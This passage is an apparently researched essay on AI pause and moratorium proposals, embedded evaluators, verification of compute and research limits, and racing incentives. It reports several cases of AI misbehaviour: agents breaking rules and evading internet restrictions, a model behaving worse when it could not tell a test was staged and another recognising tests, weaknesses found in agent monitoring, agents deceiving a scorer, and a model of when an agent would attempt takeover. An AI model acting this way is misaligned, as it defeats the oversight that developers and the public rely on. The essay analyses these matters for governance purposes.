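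Since October 2026, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, has less access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

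OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, but the programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff they can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

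METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings. In an NPR report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

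METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two outsiders took only three weeks to find previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its own agents.

More access would not solve every problem. Evaluators can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so they delegate much of the reading to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the AI's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators also need companies to invite them back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that needing good working relationships made METR more reluctant to contest redactions. Readers have to take redacted findings largely on trust, as with METR's estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,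 Part 2*, proposes legislation to provide for embedded evaluators. Such legislation could make evaluators less dependent on the companies if someone other than the companies appointed them.

### Whether the methods must work the first time

Developers carry out all these checks on systems that people can still correct. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is what makes alignment so difficult. Developers can learn from failures in these systems, but once a system is capable of taking control permanently, a single failure could be final. Alignment methods must therefore work on the first such system, even though developers will have tried them only on less capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but may be unable to reach if something goes wrong after launch.

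A record of good behaviour could therefore mislead testers. In the earlier calculation, an agent gains from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success, *p*, exceeds *v*, its expected score from cooperating. If *v* is 0.3, the agent cooperates when *p* is 1%, 10% or 25%, just as an aligned agent would, and attempts a takeover only when *p* exceeds 30%. Testers could stage an opportunity to take over, but a system able to exploit a real opportunity might well recognise a staged one.

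Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn from earlier failures. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, many faults should appear while they are still small, and developers can correct them before building the next one. Misaligned models will also differ from one another. One with a *v* of 0.02 would try to take control with only a 3% chance of success, and would probably fail and reveal that the training method can produce such goals. The Hugging Face agents fit this reply, because they broke rules in plain language long before they could have taken lasting control, and OpenAI designed new tests as a result.

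The reply assumes that developers correct the cause of a failure. If they retrain a model until it passes a test, they may have given it better goals or only taught it to recognise the test. The reply also assumes that developers have enough time between steps, and faster AI research would leave them less.

To help settle the matter, a developer could use smaller models to predict how often a new model will misbehave on realistic tasks before training it, then publish the prediction and the result. Accurate predictions over several generations, including one with a large jump in ability, would support Christiano's view. Interpretability methods that kept finding hidden goals planted by another team as models became more capable would also support it. Faults that appeared only above a certain level of ability, or corrections that stopped working in the next generation, would support Yudkowsky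 and Soares. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is some evidence for their argument, because the model behaved worse when it could no longer tell that the situation was staged. But Sonnet 4.5 could not have taken control of anything, and no experiment on a controllable system can include a real chance to take control.

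## How a moratorium would work and be verified

A moratorium needs rules about what developers must stop doing and a way to check that they have stopped. Governments could probably detect most large training runs, because these need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. Research into better training methods is much harder to detect, since some of it needs only a few chips. Each improvement in these methods also makes any fixed limit on training less effective.

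### What the proposals would stop

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Later proposals include a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared limits suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the waiting period that Amodei wants to write into law.

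| Proposal | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers, at first voluntarily | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
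| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | Member countries, which would put pressure on the rest | The ability to build superintelligence safely |
| Pachocki's limits, 22 November 2026 | Models beyond an agreed level of capability | Developers that agree | A concrete advance in monitoring AI |
| Amodei's waiting period, 30 November 2026 | Using a new model to develop more capable ones | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |

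No pause followed the 2023 letter, although its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI criticised the fixed length of the proposed pause. He preferred a rule under which all frontier developers would pause whenever one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model. Developers could commit to this through contracts with the same auditor, though he thought governments should eventually enforce the rule.

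The 2025 Statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, gives conditions for ending a ban but doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Either ban would be hard to enforce as worded, because nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence. Inspectors need something they can measure before a superintelligence exists, such as the compute a training run uses, a model's test scores or the work a company gives the model.

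### Limits based on capability

Several companies have promised to have certain safeguards ready once a model gains a dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. To test for this, a company could have the model guide a novice through a harmless task of the same difficulty. Such a test is closely tied to the danger, but it is slow and expensive, and it covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

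Pachocki wants a limit that would also cover abilities nobody has foreseen, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggests basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen, calculated with the same −log *p* that developers reduce in training. With natural logarithms, an average error of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct fragment of text a probability of 37%, and an average error of 0.69 means 50%.

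GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. As scores fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and hacking that had not been obvious in advance. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score limit and not cross it until they have, for example, a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he gave no value for the first limit and no starting date.

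Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity accounts for better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A developer can also track perplexity during training and stop at the limit. But scores from different companies are not directly comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average error per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their average errors are 1.00 and 0.77. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters and testing every model on the same unpublished text.

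Perplexity misses some gains in capability, and these would be harder to correct for. In a list of the measure's weaknesses in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason in writing makes it far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years. Pachocki intends to combine perplexity with other measurements but has not said which.

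### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposal would let companies train a more capable model but restrict how they use it. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A long wait before a company can use a new model to develop the next one has its greatest effect when self-improvement is fastest. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with its existing tools, and a new model would cut this to 90. If the company must wait 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work during the wait and the other half in 45 days, so the job takes 135 days instead of 90. If the new model could do the whole job in ten days, the same wait would lengthen the job to 95 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic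 is trying would lengthen it to only about 23.

To enforce the rule, inspectors would need to know which model did which piece of work. A company could log this, but the exemption for safety work would be hard to police because some alignment methods, such as training from human feedback, also make models more useful.

Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but doesn't propose specific thresholds. His plan also includes compulsory risk assessments. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but doubts that anyone could write the requirement in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. Amodei rejects a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

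### The draft treaty

MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed plan for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused.

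The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper threshold is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure, which members could change later, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models.

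The agreement would ban anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice. If a country or group broke the rules, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the project with anything from a cyberattack to the bombing of a data centre. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. Bombing one in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so the United States and China would each have to rely mainly on the other's wish to preserve the agreement.

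The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Members would need to agree on what evidence of safety was enough to end the halt. Current methods cannot provide that evidence, because a model may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test. A government that expected to win a renewed race would also have a motive to accept weaker evidence.

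### What a compute threshold can restrain

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in AI training, and a well-run training program might use 40% of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP on one chip takes

10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 79 years. Sixteen chips need about five years, and 1,000 chips need 29 days. Anyone who wanted to break the upper threshold quickly would need far more chips than the agreement lets people keep unmonitored. The lower threshold is much easier to break in secret, because 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

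Several groups could also pool their chips over the internet. Sixty clusters of 16 chips could finish the larger run in a month if the connections between them did not slow the work. Slow connections are a serious obstacle in practice, and an agreement would have to discourage research that might overcome it.

Better algorithms would weaken both thresholds. If developers learned each year to get the same performance from a third of the compute, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^24 / 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

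| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same performance | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |

Early in the fifth year, the requirement would drop below 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could legally train the model without asking permission. At the same rate, the compute needed to train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fall within the upper threshold about 15 months after R1. The coalition could keep lowering the thresholds, but then it would have to monitor more and more ordinary work, such as university projects. The draft treaty restricts research partly to avoid this.

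### Finding chips and checking their use

Governments can control chips more easily than software because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. To find chips already sold, governments would have to use sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence agencies and informants.

The chip count would have to be extremely accurate. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If those chips were kept in one place, they would draw more than ten megawatts, which investigators might notice. A thousand missing chips would take about a month but draw only about a tenth of the power, no more than many ordinary factories use.

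Inspectors would also have to check what the chips in a declared data centre were doing, since companies could still run existing models there. Pre-training keeps many chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas answering a customer's question occupies a few chips briefly, so power use and network traffic provide some evidence of which is happening. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time writing answers or carrying out tasks, just as it does for customers.

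Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms, built into the chips, that would show whether a chip was training a model or running one. These mechanisms would allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses, but only if a government with physical possession of the chips could not defeat them.

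### Checking what researchers do

Research restrictions are harder to verify because researchers can make many advances without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is less than half the number the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group with few chips would often not know which of its discoveries were useful.

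Scher lists 28 measures for checking on researchers or preventing forbidden work. At companies that declare themselves, full-time auditors could review research plans, code and experiment records. The US nuclear regulator has had a similar arrangement since 1978, with inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. Auditors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared research does not explain. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could scan the company's code and report only apparent violations. But the auditors would need to know that the system had been shown all the code, had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the inspection.

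Detecting hidden projects requires other methods, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first among them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Larger projects are more likely to be reported. If each staff member independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that it is exposed that year is 63% with 100 staff and about 10% with ten. A project run mostly by AI agents might employ very few people who could report it.

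Governments could also question researchers and search their offices under international warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has yet demanded one. An AI treaty would need countries to demand such inspections, probably of their rivals' most sensitive facilities.

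Imperfect enforcement could still slow research considerably. Scher informally estimates that criminalisation would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this estimate speculative, and it depends on how credible enforcement is. In the growth model used earlier, with λ at 0.6, a tenth of the effort produces about a quarter of the progress. A hundredfold cut in the compute needed for a given performance would then take about 17 years instead of just over four. With 1% of the effort, it would take more than 60 years.

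It is also less informative if AI systems do the research, because the threat of prison does not deter them. They are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Scher therefore includes measures to monitor what models on declared chips are working on, and to stop models that can do AI research from spreading. He adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people.

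### Privacy and open science

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, though counting all software engineers and chip company employees would raise the number to tens of millions. Inspectors might question the people of most concern about past work and oversee monitoring software on their work computers. Some might face lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Searching what people ask AI models to do would affect many more people, most of whom have nothing to do with AI research. Automated monitoring could be set to report only signs of forbidden work, but users would have to trust governments not to look for anything else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect fewer than if AI development continues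 as it is now.

AI researchers often publish their methods and code for anyone to use. Under some of Scher's measures, researchers in sensitive areas would have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. The review would have to come first because nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. But secrecy would also make inspectors' work harder, since open publication is one of the easiest ways for them to learn what researchers are doing.

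How much science this would affect depends on what the treaty prohibits, which Scher deliberately leaves open. A method that makes it cheaper to train a model for medical research may also make it cheaper to train a dangerous one. Banning all such methods would stop a great deal of useful work, but if the ban covered only methods intended for frontier models, researchers could easily claim that theirs had another purpose.

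### What governments could do now

Governments could begin enforcing and verifying parts of a moratorium without new technology. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips, and governments could require owners to declare large chip clusters and let inspectors into known data centres. Whistleblower rewards, resident inspectors and international interviews have precedents.

Other parts are not ready. Inspectors would need chips that reliably prove how their owners used them, and AI code reviewers that both sides trust. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every small cluster. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that their proposed agreement would be sufficient if countries put it into effect then, but warned that further progress in AI could make it less effective. AI systems now do more of the research than they did then, and with each year of delay there are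 more chips for inspectors to find and more published algorithms that nobody can withdraw.

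## What a pause would gain and what it would cost

A pause gives people time for alignment research, for strengthening computer security and other defences, and for building institutions that can oversee AI companies, but it does not itself make AI systems safer. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" for such work. They asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing AI internationally. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

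The gain from a pause depends on how much alignment work researchers can do without more capable models. If ten years of work remain and researchers can do only four years' worth on existing models, a ten-year pause achieves no more than a four-year one. Existing models are enough for a lot of useful work. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, found ways to reduce deception by experimenting on a small open model. But researchers couldn't study how hundreds of agents conspire to deceive a scorer until agents were able to do it.

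In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they develop products. Companies could keep doing this during a pause, but they would learn little about faults that appear only in stronger models.

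### Why rivals race towards a result they fear

If everyone fears a catastrophe, it seems that everyone should be willing to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a simple model to show why they might not. Two countries compete to deploy AGI, and whichever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is aligned, and that country wins a prize *V* while its rival gets nothing. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The country that deploys first can expect

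π*V* − (1−π)*D* − *I*,

and its rival can expect −(1−π)*D*. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being aligned.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

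When the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000 or more, both countries would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, which would leave each with zero. But a country that expects its rival to go ahead gains 70 by going first. That gain doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, because both countries suffer it whoever deploys the system. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which countries race despite expecting a loss. When the harm is 1,000, this region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as the harm increases.

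A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to race. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being aligned, letting the rival go first is worth −300 instead of −200, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. This extra incentive grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI may be the most eager to build it first. Amodei rejects a pause for the related reason that authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

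Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy AGI anyway. If one country's restraint led the other to hold back too, the choice in the middle row would be between −130 and zero, and the size of the catastrophe would matter greatly. The situation would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* defines as one where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. They consider countries that can still choose whether to start a race, whereas Tan considers a race already under way.

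Changing the payoffs could also slow the race. If the two countries agreed to split the prize equally, going first in the middle row would be worth −170 and going second −160, so neither would want to go first. Tan also proposes that developers pay a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. He admits that a large enough deposit would be impossible, because it would have to be twice each country's loss from a global catastrophe. Monitoring would reassure countries while their rivals were far from AGI, but a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

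Recursive self-improvement could make it worse to fall behind. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's argument that a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady, but could fall many years' worth of progress behind if a rival's models began improving themselves. Ord still thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger easier to see.

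### Why an agreement could weaken with time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between two countries. The leader is six months ahead, and both countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it complies for a year first, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more compute. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause.

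Whether countries keep complying depends on the payoffs. Gan assumes that mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught before its cheating succeeds ends up in an open race. It therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they catch it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383/*w*, so halving the time available doubles the detection rate needed.

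Each country loses 27*m* from monitoring and gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.056. That level deters cheating only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries could prefer to comply |
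|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detecting cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The time to catch a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

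Gan assumes that matched safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes compliance more attractive. In the case with cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Cooperation does not break down at that point.

These dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the basic example, the leader can restart immediately, inspectors never raise false alarms, and the follower has 12 months to catch a cheating leader throughout the pause. The example also counts briefly overtaking the leader as a decisive victory, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule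 and still reaches the final level first. Even when monitoring is just sufficient to deter a rational government, someone who cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The leader must also be willing to restart the race when it discovers cheating. Gan ensures this by assuming that an open race has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe. If the chance were 80%, as in his simulation of a race, the leader would at first prefer to let the rival go ahead, so its threat to race would not deter cheating. Countries could then sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research had made a race less deadly. Gan's numbers are invented, but his model shows a real weakness in any pause that limits training but not the supply of chips. Governments could reduce this weakness by limiting how many new chips companies make.

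### A sudden jump, or a boom that never restarts

The same accumulation of chips could cause a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. If compute doubled every six months, a two-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, progress would resume four times as fast.

In his simulation, safety research during the pause more than makes up for this. Two racing countries have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a shared two-year pause cuts that to about 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the second country's project remains dangerous until it also finishes, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%. Gan also assumes that a year of safety research reduces later danger by nearly two thirds, a figure he chose to fit the forecasting group's judgement.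 If research achieved less, the jump would matter more. Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the limits in steps.

Some people have the opposite worry, that a halted investment boom might never restart. Companies build data centres because investors expect better models to earn more money, and a long pause could scare those investors away. But if investment collapsed, fewer chips would accumulate, so the jump would be smaller and a cheat would have less compute to use. The two objections therefore can't both apply fully. Companies could also keep selling today's models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using these models and finding new applications for them.

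The stock market has provided only weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November 2026 when it announced a delay in training, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, and investors might react differently to a halt of several years than to a delay of six weeks.

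### Stopping alone

Opponents often object that a pause would let whoever ignored it win, especially China. Scott Alexander satirises this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter keeps proposing a pause that America and China could both monitor, and an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. The objection does apply to countries or companies that stop without an agreement.

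A country with a clear lead might be able to stop briefly. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead can halt for 12 months before its rival catches up, because the rival initially gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. Slowing down for longer can backfire. Gan simulates a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, under which the leading country's researchers use an older model. In the simulation, the rule reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68% but raises the global chance from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most when its systems are most dangerous, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

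People who want a global pause also disagree about whether companies should stop alone. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* discusses Alexander's objection to SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. The world would then depend on companies that take alignment seriously, and Alexander thinks telling them to stop alone would hurt the world's chances. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. In Tan's terms, they disagree about whether one company's restraint would change what its rivals do.

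### Who would hold the power

A pause gives someone the power to decide who may train which models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects rules aimed at the largest companies to protect those companies, because they can afford lawyers to shape the rules.

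These are good reasons for courts, legislatures and several countries to share control of a pause, but weaker reasons to continue the race, because the winner could gain far more power than any regulator and be subject to no court or legislature.

### The people who would die waiting

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, more people would die if it were delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without better medicine. He finds that for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

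If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would let them live another 1,000, building it would increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed them was above 96%. But this compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a pause only delays it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people alive today on average if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year might reduce the risk that much if it was used well, though the tenth year of a pause might not.

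Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's view that in many cases it would be best to reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, researchers could study the dangerous system itself. But developers would have to recognise the right moment to pause and resist great pressure to use what they had built.

The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he put off analysing how best to reduce existential risk, which would also affect the right timing. A commenter on the LessWrong version worried that people would cite the paper in support of going faster, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that concern for people alive today could be one part of a fuller ethical view.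 Anyone who also values future generations should accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent them from ever living.

### What actual pauses have done

The 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause had little visible effect on training. In May of that year, Google announced that it was training its Gemini models, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company.

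The halts of 2026 were decisions by individual companies about their own work.

| Company and scope | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack in July | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Other development and existing products |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | Preparation of Astra for release |
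| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work with less capable models |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | None; the company called the delay proactive | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and research with existing models |
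| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days, as an experiment | Safety work with the new model, and all work with older ones |

OpenAI pointed to the incident of 20 September to explain its halt that month, whereas the Associated Press linked the halt to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. No outside assessors were stationed at OpenAI at the time, so the public had to rely mainly on the company's account of what had stopped.

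OpenAI used the August halt to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised it was being tested in about half of them, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. OpenAI began releasing it in September anyway. Rodriguez also notes that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, which is the kind of pressure Tan models.

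Anthropic delayed training to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That is good evidence that it used the time, though it is unclear from the total how many were serious. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. Meanwhile, Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

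Outsiders cannot easily check this delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic's own documents. The delay was probably real, though, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work. METR's staff inside the company might be able to check it, but METR has not published a finding.

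Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models led to a system that nobody could stop, six such waits would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay doing so whether or not its rivals do.

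Amodei judges delays against his competitors' schedules, while Häggström judges them against the time needed to avert a catastrophe. A six-week delay can set Anthropic back against its competitors and still be far too short for research that might take years. Amodei's recommendation of 60 to 90 days suggests that he would also prefer a longer wait, but he wants a law that makes his competitors wait too.

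### Restraint in genetics and cloning

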